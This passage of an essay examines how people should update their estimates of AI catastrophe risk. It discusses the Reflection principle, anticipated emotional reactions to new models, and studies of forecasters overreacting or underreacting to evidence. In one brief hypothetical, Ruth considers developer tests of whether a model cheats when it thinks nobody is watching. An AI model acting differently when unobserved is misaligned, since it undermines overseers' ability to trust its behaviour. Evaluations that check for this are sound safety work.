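She would learn most by making the new estimate before looking at the old ones, so that they don't anchor it, and then making another by a different method. She might get 10% by multiplying the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe, and 30% by asking what would have to go right to avoid it. She would then know that at least one method is off, which she couldn't have learned by using the first method twice.

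## Whether to trust the reaction you foresee

A new estimate of AI risk has to account for the next AI model, which Ruth expects to frighten her. The anticipation argument works only if her fear is evidence about AI, and it might only reflect how she tends to react.

Part of the trouble is that people say "I'd be at 50%" when they mean they'd be very scared. A person's *explicit credence* is the number she reaches by deliberate reasoning and is willing to state. Her *gut reaction* is her felt sense of how real or frightening something is, and it can differ from her explicit credence for years. When Carlsmith first heard about AI risk in 2013, he laughed. He later took the argument seriously but still couldn't picture the danger. He asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute how to imagine AI killing people, and the answer, "whirling knives", doesn't seem to have helped him picture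 it.

### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule that would settle the matter in favour of the foreseen reaction. He called it Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it roughly like this:

P₀(H | P₁(H) = r) = r

P₀ is your credence today and P₁ is your credence at some later time. Under the rule, you should give H a probability of r on the supposition that you will later give it a probability of r. So if you are sure you'll be at 50% next year, you should be at 50% now. If you aren't sure, today's credence should be the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely each is.

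Reflection sounds like conservation of expected evidence, but it is a stronger requirement because it applies to the credences you will actually have, whatever causes them. If Ruth thinks a startling AI model would justify an estimate of 12% but expects to panic and raise her estimate to 50%, she can satisfy conservation of expected evidence and still violate Reflection.

People who won't put a probability on each possible reaction can use a looser version, van Fraassen's General Reflection principle. It requires only that your present opinion lie within the range of opinions you think you might come to hold (Talbott 2008, *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*). The man in the GPT-6 example, who says 10% today and expects to say either 50% or 10% later, only just satisfies this. He would fail if he expected to say 15% even after an unimpressive GPT-6. People therefore violate the looser rule only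 if they expect to be more worried whatever happens, or calmer whatever happens.

### The drug, the dinner and the nervous flyer

Philosophers soon found cases in which following Reflection is clearly a mistake. Briggs sorts them into six types, and David Christensen's example from 1991 is the simplest. A drug called LSQ makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. You know you're about to take it, so you know you'll soon be 99% sure that you can fly. Under Reflection, you should be 99% sure now, but taking the drug is no evidence that you can fly.

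William Talbott's example, from the same year, relies on ordinary forgetting instead of drugs. You are eating spaghetti for dinner. You know that you'll eventually forget this meal and remember only that you eat spaghetti about one night in ten. You will then assign a 10% probability to having eaten it tonight. According to Reflection, you should therefore assign 10% now, even though you are eating the spaghetti.

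Carlsmith gives his own counterexample, which is much closer to the case of AI. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once she is on the plane. Carlsmith says she should not raise her estimate now.

Suppose that on the ground she puts the chance of a crash at one in ten million, but she knows that in the air she'll put it at 1%. She'll be more afraid on board, but she won't learn anything there that could justify the higher estimate, since she already knows that she'll be on a plane and that planes make odd noises.

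The betting argument against inconsistent people also works against her. Before boarding, she sells a friend who knows about her phobia a ticket that pays $10,000 if the plane crashes. She values it at a tenth of a cent, so she is happy to sell it for one cent. In the air she values it at $100, so she buys it back for $90. She has lost $89.99 whether or not the plane crashes. Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a more general version of this argument. But if the argument showed that her credence on the ground was too low, she would have to start believing that one flight in a hundred crashes.

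Briggs answers that a sure loss can expose either contradictory beliefs or what Briggs calls self-doubt, the suspicion that your own beliefs are out of order. Self-doubters must be wrong about something, either the suspicion or one of the suspect beliefs, but they may have excellent evidence for the suspicion, as the flyer does. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) goes further, arguing that once you drop some "dubious infallibility assumptions", a person who violates Reflection but updates in the standard Bayesian way isn't open to a sure loss, while a person who updates in some other way still is. On that view, the flyer's opinion on the ground is fine, and she loses money because of how she changes her mind on the plane.

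Van Fraassen (1995) later remarked that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew that he would lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast instead of adopting his future opinions in advance.

### The conditions for deferring

Briggs repairs the principle by restricting it, so that you must defer to your later credence only if you're certain that you'll respond to the evidence as you now think you should, and that whatever you then think you've learned will be true. The drug and the phobia fail the first condition. So does the forgotten dinner, because someone who responded properly to all her evidence would still know what she ate. Briggs derives the restricted principle from the ordinary rules of probability plus some idealising assumptions.

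You should defer to a later self who knows everything you know and more, and who reasons well. Ruth's later self will have seen the next model, but she may not keep in mind everything Ruth knows now. On the night of a launch, everybody will be talking about what the model can do, and, in a milder version of the forgotten dinner, she may not think of a reassuring result she read about in March.

The evidence can also mislead her, even if nobody lies. In an example that Briggs takes from Patrick Maher, a magician called Persi will tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows. If he doesn't, he'll guess, but he is so eloquent that you'll be certain he's right either way. Suppose you foresee becoming certain of heads. There is a 90% chance that Persi knows the coin landed heads and a 5% chance that he guessed heads correctly, so you should now be 95% confident in heads.

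A product launch resembles the Persi case in that the company chooses which tasks to show. A viewer may be equally impressed whether the model succeeds at such tasks every time or one time in ten. If Ruth knows she won't be able to tell the difference, she should partly discount the reaction she foresees now. The same applies to anyone who expects a company's safety presentation to reassure them.

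In Briggs's own example, you have no firm opinion on whether God exists, and you're thinking of studying at a university where all the professors think people may choose what to believe. You are 90% sure that if you spend years there, you'll come out believing in God. Enrolling isn't evidence that God exists. But the professors might teach you to notice evidence you've been missing, in which case your later belief deserves weight. Or they might just lower your standards of evidence, or do some of both.

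People who take jobs in AI can sometimes foresee how their opinions will change. A programmer who joins an AI safety organisation may be able to predict that in a year she'll put the risk at 40%, because nearly everyone there does. Another who joins a company that sells AI may be able to predict that he'll stop worrying. How much of that future opinion either should adopt today depends on how much of the change would come from things they'd learn from their colleagues, and how much from simply being around people who hold that opinion.

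Sometimes you should defer even though it feels wrong. A scientist at a small university thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking theory, but she knows that most people in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Luc Bovens, who invented an earlier version of the example, used it against Reflection, since expecting evidence against a theory isn't the same as having it. Briggs disagrees. If the scientist expects her doubts to be sound and the evidence behind them not to mislead her, she should be doubtful already. So should a man who has just read an unanswerable argument for doom, if the last five unanswerable arguments he read fell apart within a month. (It makes no difference if they were arguments that AI is perfectly safe.)

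### How much to take off

Hardly anyone can be certain of meeting Briggs's conditions, so Briggs also gives a rule for people who come close:

P₀(H | P₁(H) = r) = r − D

D, the expected distortion, is the number of points by which you expect r to exceed what your evidence will then support. If you expect to react too weakly, D is negative and you should add to r.

Take the man in the GPT-6 example again. He gives an 80% chance to the model being scary smart, which would put him at 50%, and he'd be at 10% otherwise. Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance that his 50% would be a sound response to the model and a 30% chance that he'd be panicking, with evidence that really supported only 20%. The expected distortion is 30% of 30 points, or nine points, so he should count his future 50% as 41%. His credence today should be:

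0.8 × 41% + 0.2 × 10% = about 35%

Allowing for a fairly serious chance that he is just panicking lowers his estimate from 42% to 35%, which is still far above the 10% he started with. So possible panic is a reason to lower the estimate a little, but he would have to be almost certain he was panicking to ignore the reaction altogether.

He should also consider that he might underreact. If he thinks he is as likely to be too calm as too scared, and by as much, the errors cancel and he can accept his future 50% without adjusting it. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe such a person, Rational Joe, who knows that he misjudges evidence but doesn't expect to err in any particular direction. Briggs points out that someone could satisfy Reflection this way by luck, just because he has no useful information about how he'll go wrong.

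How much you discount a foreseen estimate can depend on how extreme it is. Briggs notes that if you are 45% confident in a hard-to-check hypothesis tomorrow, you may well have reasoned sensibly, whereas complete certainty would more likely be a mistake. By the same logic, someone who expects their estimate to be 20% after a launch can defer to it more readily than someone who expects 99%.

However, the rule can't settle the hardest case, because D measures the gap between the future credence and what *you now think* the evidence would support. The man who tried to be careful wrote down 20% for a scary smart GPT-6, but he will actually be at 50% when he sees it. By his present judgment, the distortion is 30 points, and subtracting it from 50% gives back the 20% he wrote down. That is fine if he chose 20% after thinking hard, but if he chose it because GPT-6 is far away and he didn't imagine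 it vividly, applying the rule just repeats his mistake. He needs some reason from outside the formula to think that either his present or his future judgment is better.

### Carlsmith's reasons for trusting the later self

Carlsmith's main reason for trusting the reaction he foresees is that his future self will have more data. He calls forecasting the future "a dicey game already", and his future self will have lived through the period he is now trying to forecast.

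Carlsmith also thinks that people have to see some things before they can properly grasp them. Young men have gone to war dreaming of glory and come back with a very different picture of it. Beforehand, many would have said they expected the trenches to be unpleasant and some of their friends to die, but they believed this only in the abstract. Carlsmith thinks that understanding words like "superintelligence" takes the same kind of realisation, and that people who worry about AI in the abstract may be like those recruits.

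Carlsmith's examples don't all support the same conclusion. He says that a journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but that he would trust the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means. P(doom) looks more like the count. The soldier has learned how bad a death at the front is, but may know no better than the journalist how many more there will be. Carlsmith also describes a patient who knows that he will die someday and then sees from his scans that he has months to live. He learns when and how he will die, but what strikes him so hard is that he will die at all, which he already knew. The shock changes what he wants to do with his time. Ruth might likewise see a startling AI model and decide to spend her evenings differently, without having any reason to change her 10% estimate.

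Carlsmith could fairly reply that understanding what AI risk means also affects how likely people judge it to be. Whether people can control a superintelligent system depends on what the system would be like, so someone who pictures a slightly better search engine will misjudge the probability of disaster as well as how bad it would be. This seems right, but it helps most with people whose estimate is low because they picture a weak system. Someone who already pictures a system far cleverer than any human, and expects people to control it for some stated reason, won't find out that the reason is bad just by seeing the system.

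Being close to an event can also make people worse judges of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a witness who picks a man out of a line-up because she saw the murder at close range, then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially when they were under stress at the time. She has better evidence than anyone who wasn't there, but also a specific reason to trust it less than she does. Another example in the entry shows why people shouldn't dismiss their alarm too quickly. If somebody tells you that you've swallowed a hallucinogenic drug, you should normally stop and think, but perhaps not if he is a smirking, known practical joker. A stranger's remark that people who worry about AI are paranoid is about as weak a reason to doubt your alarm.

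### Surprise at things already known

Some of Carlsmith's own experiences suggest that his gut reacts late to things he already knew. He had expected language models to improve fast, had no theory on which progress would stop, and knew more than many people about what was happening. But when he first tried one of 2023's new models, part of him reacted as though he had learned that AI was the "real deal".

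He found that he had held some rather silly beliefs at a gut level. When he first thought about advanced AI, part of him hadn't imagined that people would be able to just talk to it. He had talked to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but that somehow didn't count. Then he spoke to a somewhat smarter system that answered in a very human voice, and it was like being on the phone. He now asks why it was so hard to imagine a smarter Siri.

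The simulated town that made him wonder whether he was living in a simulation was a similar case. Beyond its cleverer characters and cute pictures, he couldn't say what made it so different from the original *Sims* computer game or from AlphaStar, an AI system that plays *StarCraft*.

Carlsmith borrows the phrase "noticing your non-confusion" from a conversation with Trevor Levin. Sometimes your head isn't surprised at all, but your gut moves from "it's probably fake somehow" to thinking that the thing is real. Carlsmith says that when this happens, you probably had information that your gut was failing to use.

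For years he took his lack of fear as a reason to doubt the argument for AI risk. He now gives it less weight, since most people don't believe in their own death at a gut level either, and nobody takes that as evidence of immortality. But if gut feelings are that poor a guide to what is real, his later alarm needs some independent support as well. The alarm deserves more weight than the earlier lack of fear only to the extent that seeing a model gives him information about the danger, and the simulated town had given him almost none.

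His advice about AI sentience has a similar difficulty. He predicts that future systems will have charismatic human avatars and will argue for their own sentience as convincingly as a person would, and he tells readers to "update now" rather than wait until then to take the possibility seriously. But a reader who expects to be moved by a charming face on a video call could also decide not to be moved by it when the time comes. A company can put such a face on almost any system, so it is very weak evidence of what the system feels. A reader can consistently do either, but is inconsistent if they expect to be moved and make no allowance for it.

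In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), the economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues argued that people's feelings about a risk often diverge from their considered view of it. The feelings depend heavily on how vividly people can picture the outcome and how soon it might happen, and much less on how probable it is. That fits the nervous flyer, and also a person who feels nothing about a danger she thinks quite likely, because it is years away and she can't picture it. So the finding casts doubt on Ruth's calm today as well as her fear tomorrow. The paper wasn't about AI, though, and it doesn't show which of the two is further from the truth.

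Loewenstein also described what he called the hot-cold empathy gap. Calm people are bad at predicting how they'll feel and act when they're worked up, and vice versa. This is a problem for the anticipation argument, which starts from a prediction made in a calm moment. When Ruth says the next model would put her at 50%, she may be wrong about both the evidence and what estimate she'll give.

Gut feelings can also catch up with explicit beliefs when nothing new has happened. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to Carlsmith's essay, the writer recalls that about six months earlier "my gut realised that one day I was going to die". During the same period, the writer came to feel what they already believed about AI risk. Their explicit beliefs seem to have stayed the same, so there was no new estimate to adopt. The reply mentions benefits of this change but warns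 about its costs. Carlsmith agrees that making a catastrophe vivid isn't always good for people. It's also unnecessary for someone who only wants an accurate credence and whose explicit reasoning is already sound.

### When a closer look calms people

Carlsmith insists that deference to your future self has to work in both directions. It would be cheating to become more scared now because your future self is more scared, but dismiss him as biased if he is calmer. If Carlsmith one day looks at a very advanced system and finds that it isn't so scary, he'll take that as evidence that he is missing something today.

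He lists several reasons why people react surprisingly little to things they had expected to fear. People tend to stop counting something as real AI once a machine can do it. In some cases, such as chess, the achievement turned out to mean less than people had thought. The scary future someone imagined may also have been stranger than the one that arrives. If they see an AI system pass a two-hour coding interview in four minutes while their daily life feels the same as before, they may conclude that this can't be what they were afraid of.

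Only the chess example gives a good reason to be calmer. In the socks example, the familiar room is reassuring, but it has no more to do with the danger than the engine noise that frightened the nervous flyer. Someone who expects to get used to each new model should correct for that, just as the flyer corrects for her fear.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers, became less impressed for a better reason. By June 2025 he had spent probably over a hundred hours building small language model tools to help produce his show. He wanted them to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips to post, and write essays with him passage by passage. He thought language models should be perfect for jobs like these, but he rated the results five out of ten, and the experience lengthened his timelines.

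He could say exactly what he had learned, which was that the models didn't get better at the job as a human editor would. A model might start making good suggestions after he had rewritten the first few paragraphs of an essay, but it lost that ability when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written notes for the next student. He concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. One of his guests, Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, had expected such work to be automated within five years even if progress stalled.

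This is much better evidence than a mood, because Patel gathered it slowly, on tasks he understood, and anyone can check the limitation he describes. But a reader who had worked through the same facts objected that the tasks were unusual. This reader shared Patel's rough date of 2032 for things "going crazy", but thought that some simple extra training would probably fix the podcast tasks, and that something other than the inability to learn on the job was holding back most useful work. So even a hundred hours of close contact with AI can mislead someone about AI in general if they spend all of them on one narrow kind of task.

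Using the models also impressed Patel. In the same essay he marvels at their written reasoning, and at giving a coding system a vague request and getting a working program ten minutes later. He thinks some people underrate AI because they haven't tried the best models on the subjects they know best. His awe came after ten minutes and his disappointment after a hundred hours. That difference may matter, because most people who imagine their reaction to the next model are probably imagining their first impression of it.

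Despite his longer timelines, he still called misaligned superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome". He gave even odds that an AI system would be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that one would learn on the job as well as a person does by 2032. The essay gives no p(doom), and it would be a mistake to infer one. Models have changed a great deal since June 2025, so anyone who wants to know whether his complaint still holds would have to repeat the experiment.

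### What would the sight add?

Before the next release, Ruth can describe what she expects to see and ask what new facts she would learn from it. Suppose she writes that the model will do a month of a programmer's work without supervision and talk like a person, and that her risk estimate will then be 50%.

She already gives the first item an 80% chance, so seeing it can raise her estimate from 10% to at most 12.5%, and only if its absence would have lowered her estimate to zero. She is practically certain of the second, so seeing it can hardly change her estimate. Nothing on her list would justify an estimate of 50%, so either the list is missing something or the reaction she foresees would come from fright rather than evidence.

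Suppose she then remembers that the developers will publish tests of whether the model cheats when it thinks nobody is watching. She doesn't know how those will come out. This is the kind of fact that could justify a large change, and she can put it into the formula. If she sees a 20% chance of very bad results, which would justify 30%, and thinks any other results would justify 5%, she should be at:

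0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

That is already her estimate, so she can expect a possible shock without changing it. If she had put the chance of very bad results at 40%, her estimate today should be 15%.

Sometimes seeing the model would give her no new facts but would make her think of something new. She might realise that she had never asked who would be able to switch it off. That question is useful, but she can ask it now, without seeing the model. If the answer worries her, the answer is her reason to change her estimate. Carlsmith rethought his 2021 estimate this way, by imagining systems that didn't exist yet.

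If she can find neither a fact nor a thought behind the reaction, she should treat it as the flyer treats hers. It may still be worth planning for. She might decide in advance not to quit her job or post a new p(doom) on the night of a launch.

The test is probably too strict for people with long experience, who often notice that something is wrong before they can say what. An engineer who has worked with these systems for years may feel uneasy about a new one and be right. Ruth can ask whether her own unease has a similar record of proving right. She doesn't work on AI, so it probably doesn't. She should also try to foresee the opinion she'll have after a month of using the model, when she'll know more and be less excited than on the first evening. She may be getting used to it by then, so she would still have to ask what, apart from time, had changed her mind.

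## Whether forecasters revise too little or too much

The commenter who guessed that a steady drift on Metaculus was twice as likely if forecasters were updating too slowly also thought that slow updating was common among forecasters in general. If so, Ruth should take her steady rise fairly seriously as a sign that she is behind the evidence. But if most people overreact to news, her rise may mean she has already gone too far. Researchers have tested forecasters for both faults on questions about elections, inflation and baseball.

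### Movement and uncertainty

Judging whether a forecaster revised too much on a given day is hard, because you'd have to know how much that day's news should have changed the forecast. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to judge a set of revisions without knowing what prompted them.

They compare *movement* with *uncertainty reduction*. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the uncertainty of the first estimate minus that of the last. For someone who updates correctly, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average.

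The proof needs only a little algebra. If a credence goes from p to q, the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows p when the news arrives, and by conservation of expected evidence the average value of q is p. So the right-hand side is zero on average, and this remains true when you add up any number of steps. (Kwa's count of one-point steps relied on the same equality.)

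You can use two fair coins to check that the average movement in your credence, measured by adding up the squared changes, equals your initial uncertainty. Your credence that both will land heads starts at 25%, so your uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. Half the time, the first coin lands tails and your credence drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. The other half, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16.

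If a forecaster's movement is too high, she keeps changing her mind without becoming any surer. Movement is too low when she becomes certain with very little back-and-forth, as you'd expect if she updates too slowly.

Suppose a forecaster climbs from 20% to 100% in eight equal steps. Each step adds 0.1² to her movement, for a total of 0.08, while her uncertainty falls from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to zero. She has moved half as much as a sound updater would on average.

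This doesn't show that she is sluggish, because a sound forecaster could make the same climb if her estimate at every stage would either rise by ten points or drop to zero. It would have a two in three chance of rising from 20%, a three in four chance of rising from 30%, and so on. One time in five it would climb smoothly to 100%, with movement of 0.08. The other four times it would drop to zero somewhere along the way, with movement averaging 0.18. Her overall average would be 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.16, as it should be.

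Augenblick and Rabin prove that this problem is general. For any amount of total movement, however small, there is some situation in which a sound updater who starts at 50% will move less than that almost half the time. So nobody can use the test on one smooth path to show that a person revises too little.

Smooth paths on many questions are stronger evidence than a single smooth path that a forecaster revises too little. Suppose she starts at 20% on each of a hundred unrelated questions, and twenty of the events happen, so her first estimates were well calibrated. On those twenty she climbs to 100% in eight equal steps, and on the other eighty she goes down to zero in two equal steps. Her total movement (the sum of her squared changes) is 20 × 0.08 + 80 × 0.02 = 3.2, whereas a sound updater would average 16. Luck is a very poor explanation for a gap that large.

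However, a single path can show that someone moves too much. A sound updater who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 5, which would take more than 500 ten-point swings. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the threshold for this 5% chance can be lowered to about 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true threshold is near 1.31, or 131 ten-point swings.

By this measure, Ruth's estimates moved too much when they went from 2% to 5% to 10%. The movement was 0.03² + 0.05², or 0.0034, but her uncertainty rose from 0.0196 to 0.09, because 10% is closer to 50% than 2% is. Too much movement is usually a sign of overreaction. But someone who updates too slowly on the way up from 2% would get the same result, because a rising step counts as too little movement only if it starts above 50%. The test can't tell overreaction from slow updating until the question has an answer.

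It is even less useful for timelines. A probability can't go above 100%, which limits how much it can sensibly move, but an expected year has no such limit. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values can be very likely for someone who updates correctly, provided that sufficiently extreme outcomes are possible. To judge a forecaster whose expected arrival date for AI swings back and forth by decades, you would also need to know how uncertain she said she was at the start.

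### Forecasters, an algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to a forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2014, in which over 3,400 volunteers gave nearly 600,000 probability estimates for 291 geopolitical events. On average, the volunteers' estimates moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and 64% of the volunteers revised too much rather than too little.

Random errors in the forecasts people report add movement, so they could explain some of the excess. But to explain all of it, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for credences near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. They also found that the same people tended to show excess movement throughout a year. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in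 the second half.

For comparison, they tested the baseball website Fangraphs, which estimates each team's chance of winning after every play by looking at how similar games turned out in the past. Over 11,753 games, its estimates moved 7% too little. On the betting exchange Betfair, with more than seven million transactions on sports matches, the odds moved 4.6% too much, and only 1.2% too much after they removed the smallest trades. (These figures come from their 2019 draft. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2021.)

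These results give the commenter's argument a lower starting probability of sluggishness. If 36% of forecasters move too little, and they are twice as likely as the others to drift steadily, the odds that a drifting forecaster is sluggish rise from 36 to 64 to 72 to 64, or about 53%. This is a rough calculation, since some of the 36% will have landed there by chance. But it suggests that someone who notices her own drift is about as likely to be sluggish as not, which gives her no clear case for moving all the way.

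The 20% excess doesn't rule out that forecasters also update too slowly. A forecaster whose estimate changes with her mood revises it a lot, but she may still be slow to react to important news. Averaging over all her forecasts could hide both faults.

In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied how individual forecasters in the same tournament updated their predictions, using over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions. They recorded how often each person updated, how large the updates were, and how often people confirmed their previous estimate instead of changing it. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters tended to make rare, large updates or keep their first answer.

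A forecaster can make a string of small revisions without being irrational. Atanasov has pointed out that someone who starts close to the right answer doesn't need large updates, and may look slow to an observer who sees only the size of her updates. In his data, people who made small updates were more accurate because their first estimates were better. Frequent updaters tended to know more about the subject, look at more information and improve over time.

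The finding is a correlation, so Ruth won't become more accurate just by splitting her revisions into smaller ones. She may also still be updating too slowly, since someone who starts far from the right answer and takes small steps will stay wrong for a long time. But the advice to "just update all the way" calls for rare, large revisions, which were typical of the weaker forecasters in this tournament.

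### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Psychologists have found since the 1960s that people in laboratories react too little to evidence, while economists have found that prices move too much. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2024), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler argue that much of the difference comes from how strong the evidence is.

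In the first experiment, 500 people recruited online read about two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. A computer chose a deck at random, showed them one card from it, and asked how likely each deck was. If diamonds make up 60% of the purple deck and 40% of the green one, seeing a diamond should raise the probability of the purple deck from 50% to 60%. Almost everyone revised their estimates in the right direction, but few could work out the exact probability, partly because the decks had awkward sizes such as 1,665 cards.

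On average, people revised their estimates too little when the correct answer was above about 64% and too much when it was below that. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as informative as they were. Earlier experiments of this kind had missed the overreaction because they rarely used evidence weak enough to produce it.

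A correct answer of 64% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, in which S is the logarithm of the true likelihood ratio:

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

On this curve, people treat a ratio of 1.1 as 1.16, a ratio of 3 as about 2.6, and a ratio of 20 as only 7.6.

One explanation for why people revise too much after weak news and too little after strong news is that they usually know which way the news points but are unsure how much it matters, so they guess something in the middle. As this explanation would predict, the errors were larger among people whose answers were more erratic, and shrank with practice.

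To repeat the card-deck test in a more realistic setting, one experiment asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, which are much stronger evidence. They switched from overreacting to underreacting in the third quarter.

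Augenblick and colleagues then studied betting on about 260,000 sporting events and about twenty years of prices for S&P 500 options, which imply probabilities for the index's future level. Nobody knows how strong the evidence in a market was on a given day, so the researchers used the time left as a substitute, because today's news is usually more informative about tomorrow than about three months from now. When much time was left, the implied probabilities moved more than the uncertainty fell. In the last two weeks before an option expired, they moved by the right amount or too little.

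### Which kind of evidence is a new AI model?

If Ruth already expected something like a new model, its release can be weak evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, even if it is strong evidence about what AI can do.

The man in the GPT-6 example had already allowed for the model in his 42% estimate, and the correct multiplier for his odds was about 1.4. This is weak evidence, so he should expect to overreact, though the experiment suggests not by much. On the fitted curve, he would multiply his odds by about 1.45 and end up at 51% instead of 50%. Double counting, which took him to 87%, is a much larger mistake than people made with the cards on average.

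Small overreactions can add up. Suppose Ruth reads ten independent news stories, each of which should multiply her odds by 1.1. Starting from 10%, she should end at 22%. If she reacts to each story as people did in the experiment, she will reach 33%. Her ten upward revisions in a row will look just like sluggish updating, but she should lower her estimate by 11 points.

With a single strong finding, she is more likely to make the opposite mistake and revise too little. Suppose researchers publish a result that should multiply her odds by 20. She should go from 10% to 69%, but on the curve she stops at 46%. If she slowly comes to accept the result as she thinks about it, she will revise upwards again, and the trend argument is then good advice.

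It matters whether a forecaster's revisions followed a few major findings or many headlines, which probably include most product launches. If she can name the one result that changed her view, and remembers arguing with herself about it for a year, she should suspect that she revised too little.

However, participants reacted less to several cards than to one equally informative card, so the ten stories might push Ruth less far than 33%. The explanation also assumes that people know which way the evidence points. With AI they often disagree, as they did over whether it is good or bad news when the rest of the world starts "freaking out". Augenblick and colleagues expect people who are unsure of the direction to keep their estimates closer to where they started.

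### The same person can do both

People can also underreact or overreact to the same evidence, depending on how the question is worded. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) showed participants an imaginary firm that was either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by zero, with random variation around both. After seeing one month's growth, participants estimated how likely the firm was to be good and, in a separate part of the experiment, how much growth they expected the next month.

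People's estimate of the chance that the firm is good should be the same number as their forecast of its growth next month. If the firm has a 62% chance of being good, its expected growth is 62% of 100 plus 38% of zero, which is 62. But when people judged whether the firm was good, 61% of their answers moved too little and 24% too much. When they forecast next month's growth, 40% moved too little and 53% too much.

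Much of the gap came from shortcuts. When people judged whether the firm was good or bad, they left their probability unchanged in 30% of cases. When they forecast growth, 21% of their answers were exactly 100 or exactly zero, as though one month had proved which sort of firm it was, and another 12% repeated the growth they had just seen. Suppose the growth was 100 and the random variation was at the experiment's highest level (a standard deviation of 100). If the firm was equally likely beforehand to be good or bad, the right forecast was about 62, but both forecasting shortcuts gave 100.

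Showing people their own probabilities while they made their forecasts hardly helped. But the gap disappeared when Fan and colleagues reworded the forecasting question to resemble the evidence less.

Ruth could have the same trouble. If she asks whether AI is the sort of technology that people can control, she may barely change her estimate after a frightening incident. If she asks what will happen next, she may picture the same incident on a larger scale. P(doom) involves both questions because it is a forecast that depends on a hidden fact about AI. The experiment doesn't show which shortcut she would use.

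### The inflation forecasters

Economists have something close to a correction factor for inflation forecasts. In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko tested whether the latest revision to a forecast predicts its remaining error. When the average forecast in a survey of US professional forecasters had just risen by one percentage point, inflation tended to come out about 1.2 points higher than the new forecast.

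In the partial-adjustment model behind the trend argument, a ratio of 1.2 means that each revision covers about 45% of the distance, since 1 ÷ (1 + 1.2) is about 0.45. Anyone who knew the ratio could have applied the trend argument with a measured number instead of a guess, by multiplying the latest revision by 1.2 and adding the result to the current forecast.

However, an average forecast can move too slowly even when each forecaster revises correctly. Suppose fifty forecasters each see a different piece of noisy evidence that inflation is rising. Each rightly revises only a little, because one piece might be a fluke. Someone who saw all fifty pieces would revise much more. The average therefore lags behind the group's combined evidence and catches up as that evidence spreads.

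Pedro Bordalo and colleagues applied the same method to individual forecasters in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), covering many economic variables besides inflation. Average forecasts again mostly underreacted to news, but individual forecasters typically overreacted. A forecaster who applied the 1.2 to her own forecasts would usually have made them worse. Ruth is also an individual, so she can't infer from a community's slow drift towards worry that she has been slow herself.

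The pattern may also change too much over time to be useful. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* (2023), Kenneth Eva and Fabian Winkler asked whether someone could have improved the forecasts at the time, knowing only the errors that forecasters had made up to then. They found that this was mostly not possible, because the relationships between revisions and errors were unstable and a correction based on earlier years often failed in later ones. There were a few exceptions, such as a persistent bias in interest-rate forecasts.

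### Does Metaculus drift?

Much of this argument started with a complaint about Metaculus. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a LessWrong post, tests whether the site's forecasts drift. It uses about 1,000 yes-or-no questions to check whether a rise in the community's median forecast on one day predicts another rise the next day.

Overall, when a forecast rose one day, it tended to fall slightly the next. The likely reason is noise, because on a question with few forecasters a single unusual prediction can move the median, which moves back when others add theirs. On the questions with the most predictions, the author found some momentum, with a correlation of very roughly 0.1 between one day's change and the next, but none over two days. The author reported having to "torture the data" to find even that much and wasn't fully convinced that the momentum existed.

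A correlation of 0.1 between one day's change and the next would mean that after a two-point rise today, you should expect a further rise of about 0.2 points tomorrow, which few people would bother to correct for.

This is good evidence that Metaculus forecasts don't drift predictably from day to day. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who was complaining about people taking six years to reach a conclusion. A forecast that drifts 20 points over a year moves about a twentieth of a point per day, which would be hard to detect among ordinary daily fluctuations. His example was also a date rather than a probability, and the post covers only yes-or-no questions.

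Lewis's calibration check for sluggishness gives some evidence about longer periods. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint about roughly a million settled prediction-market contracts, covers forecasts made from hours to years ahead and describes market probabilities as highly calibrated. That makes large, general sluggishness less likely, at least where people have money at stake. But calibration doesn't measure drift directly, and market probabilities can be right on average while moving too little on some subjects and too much on others.

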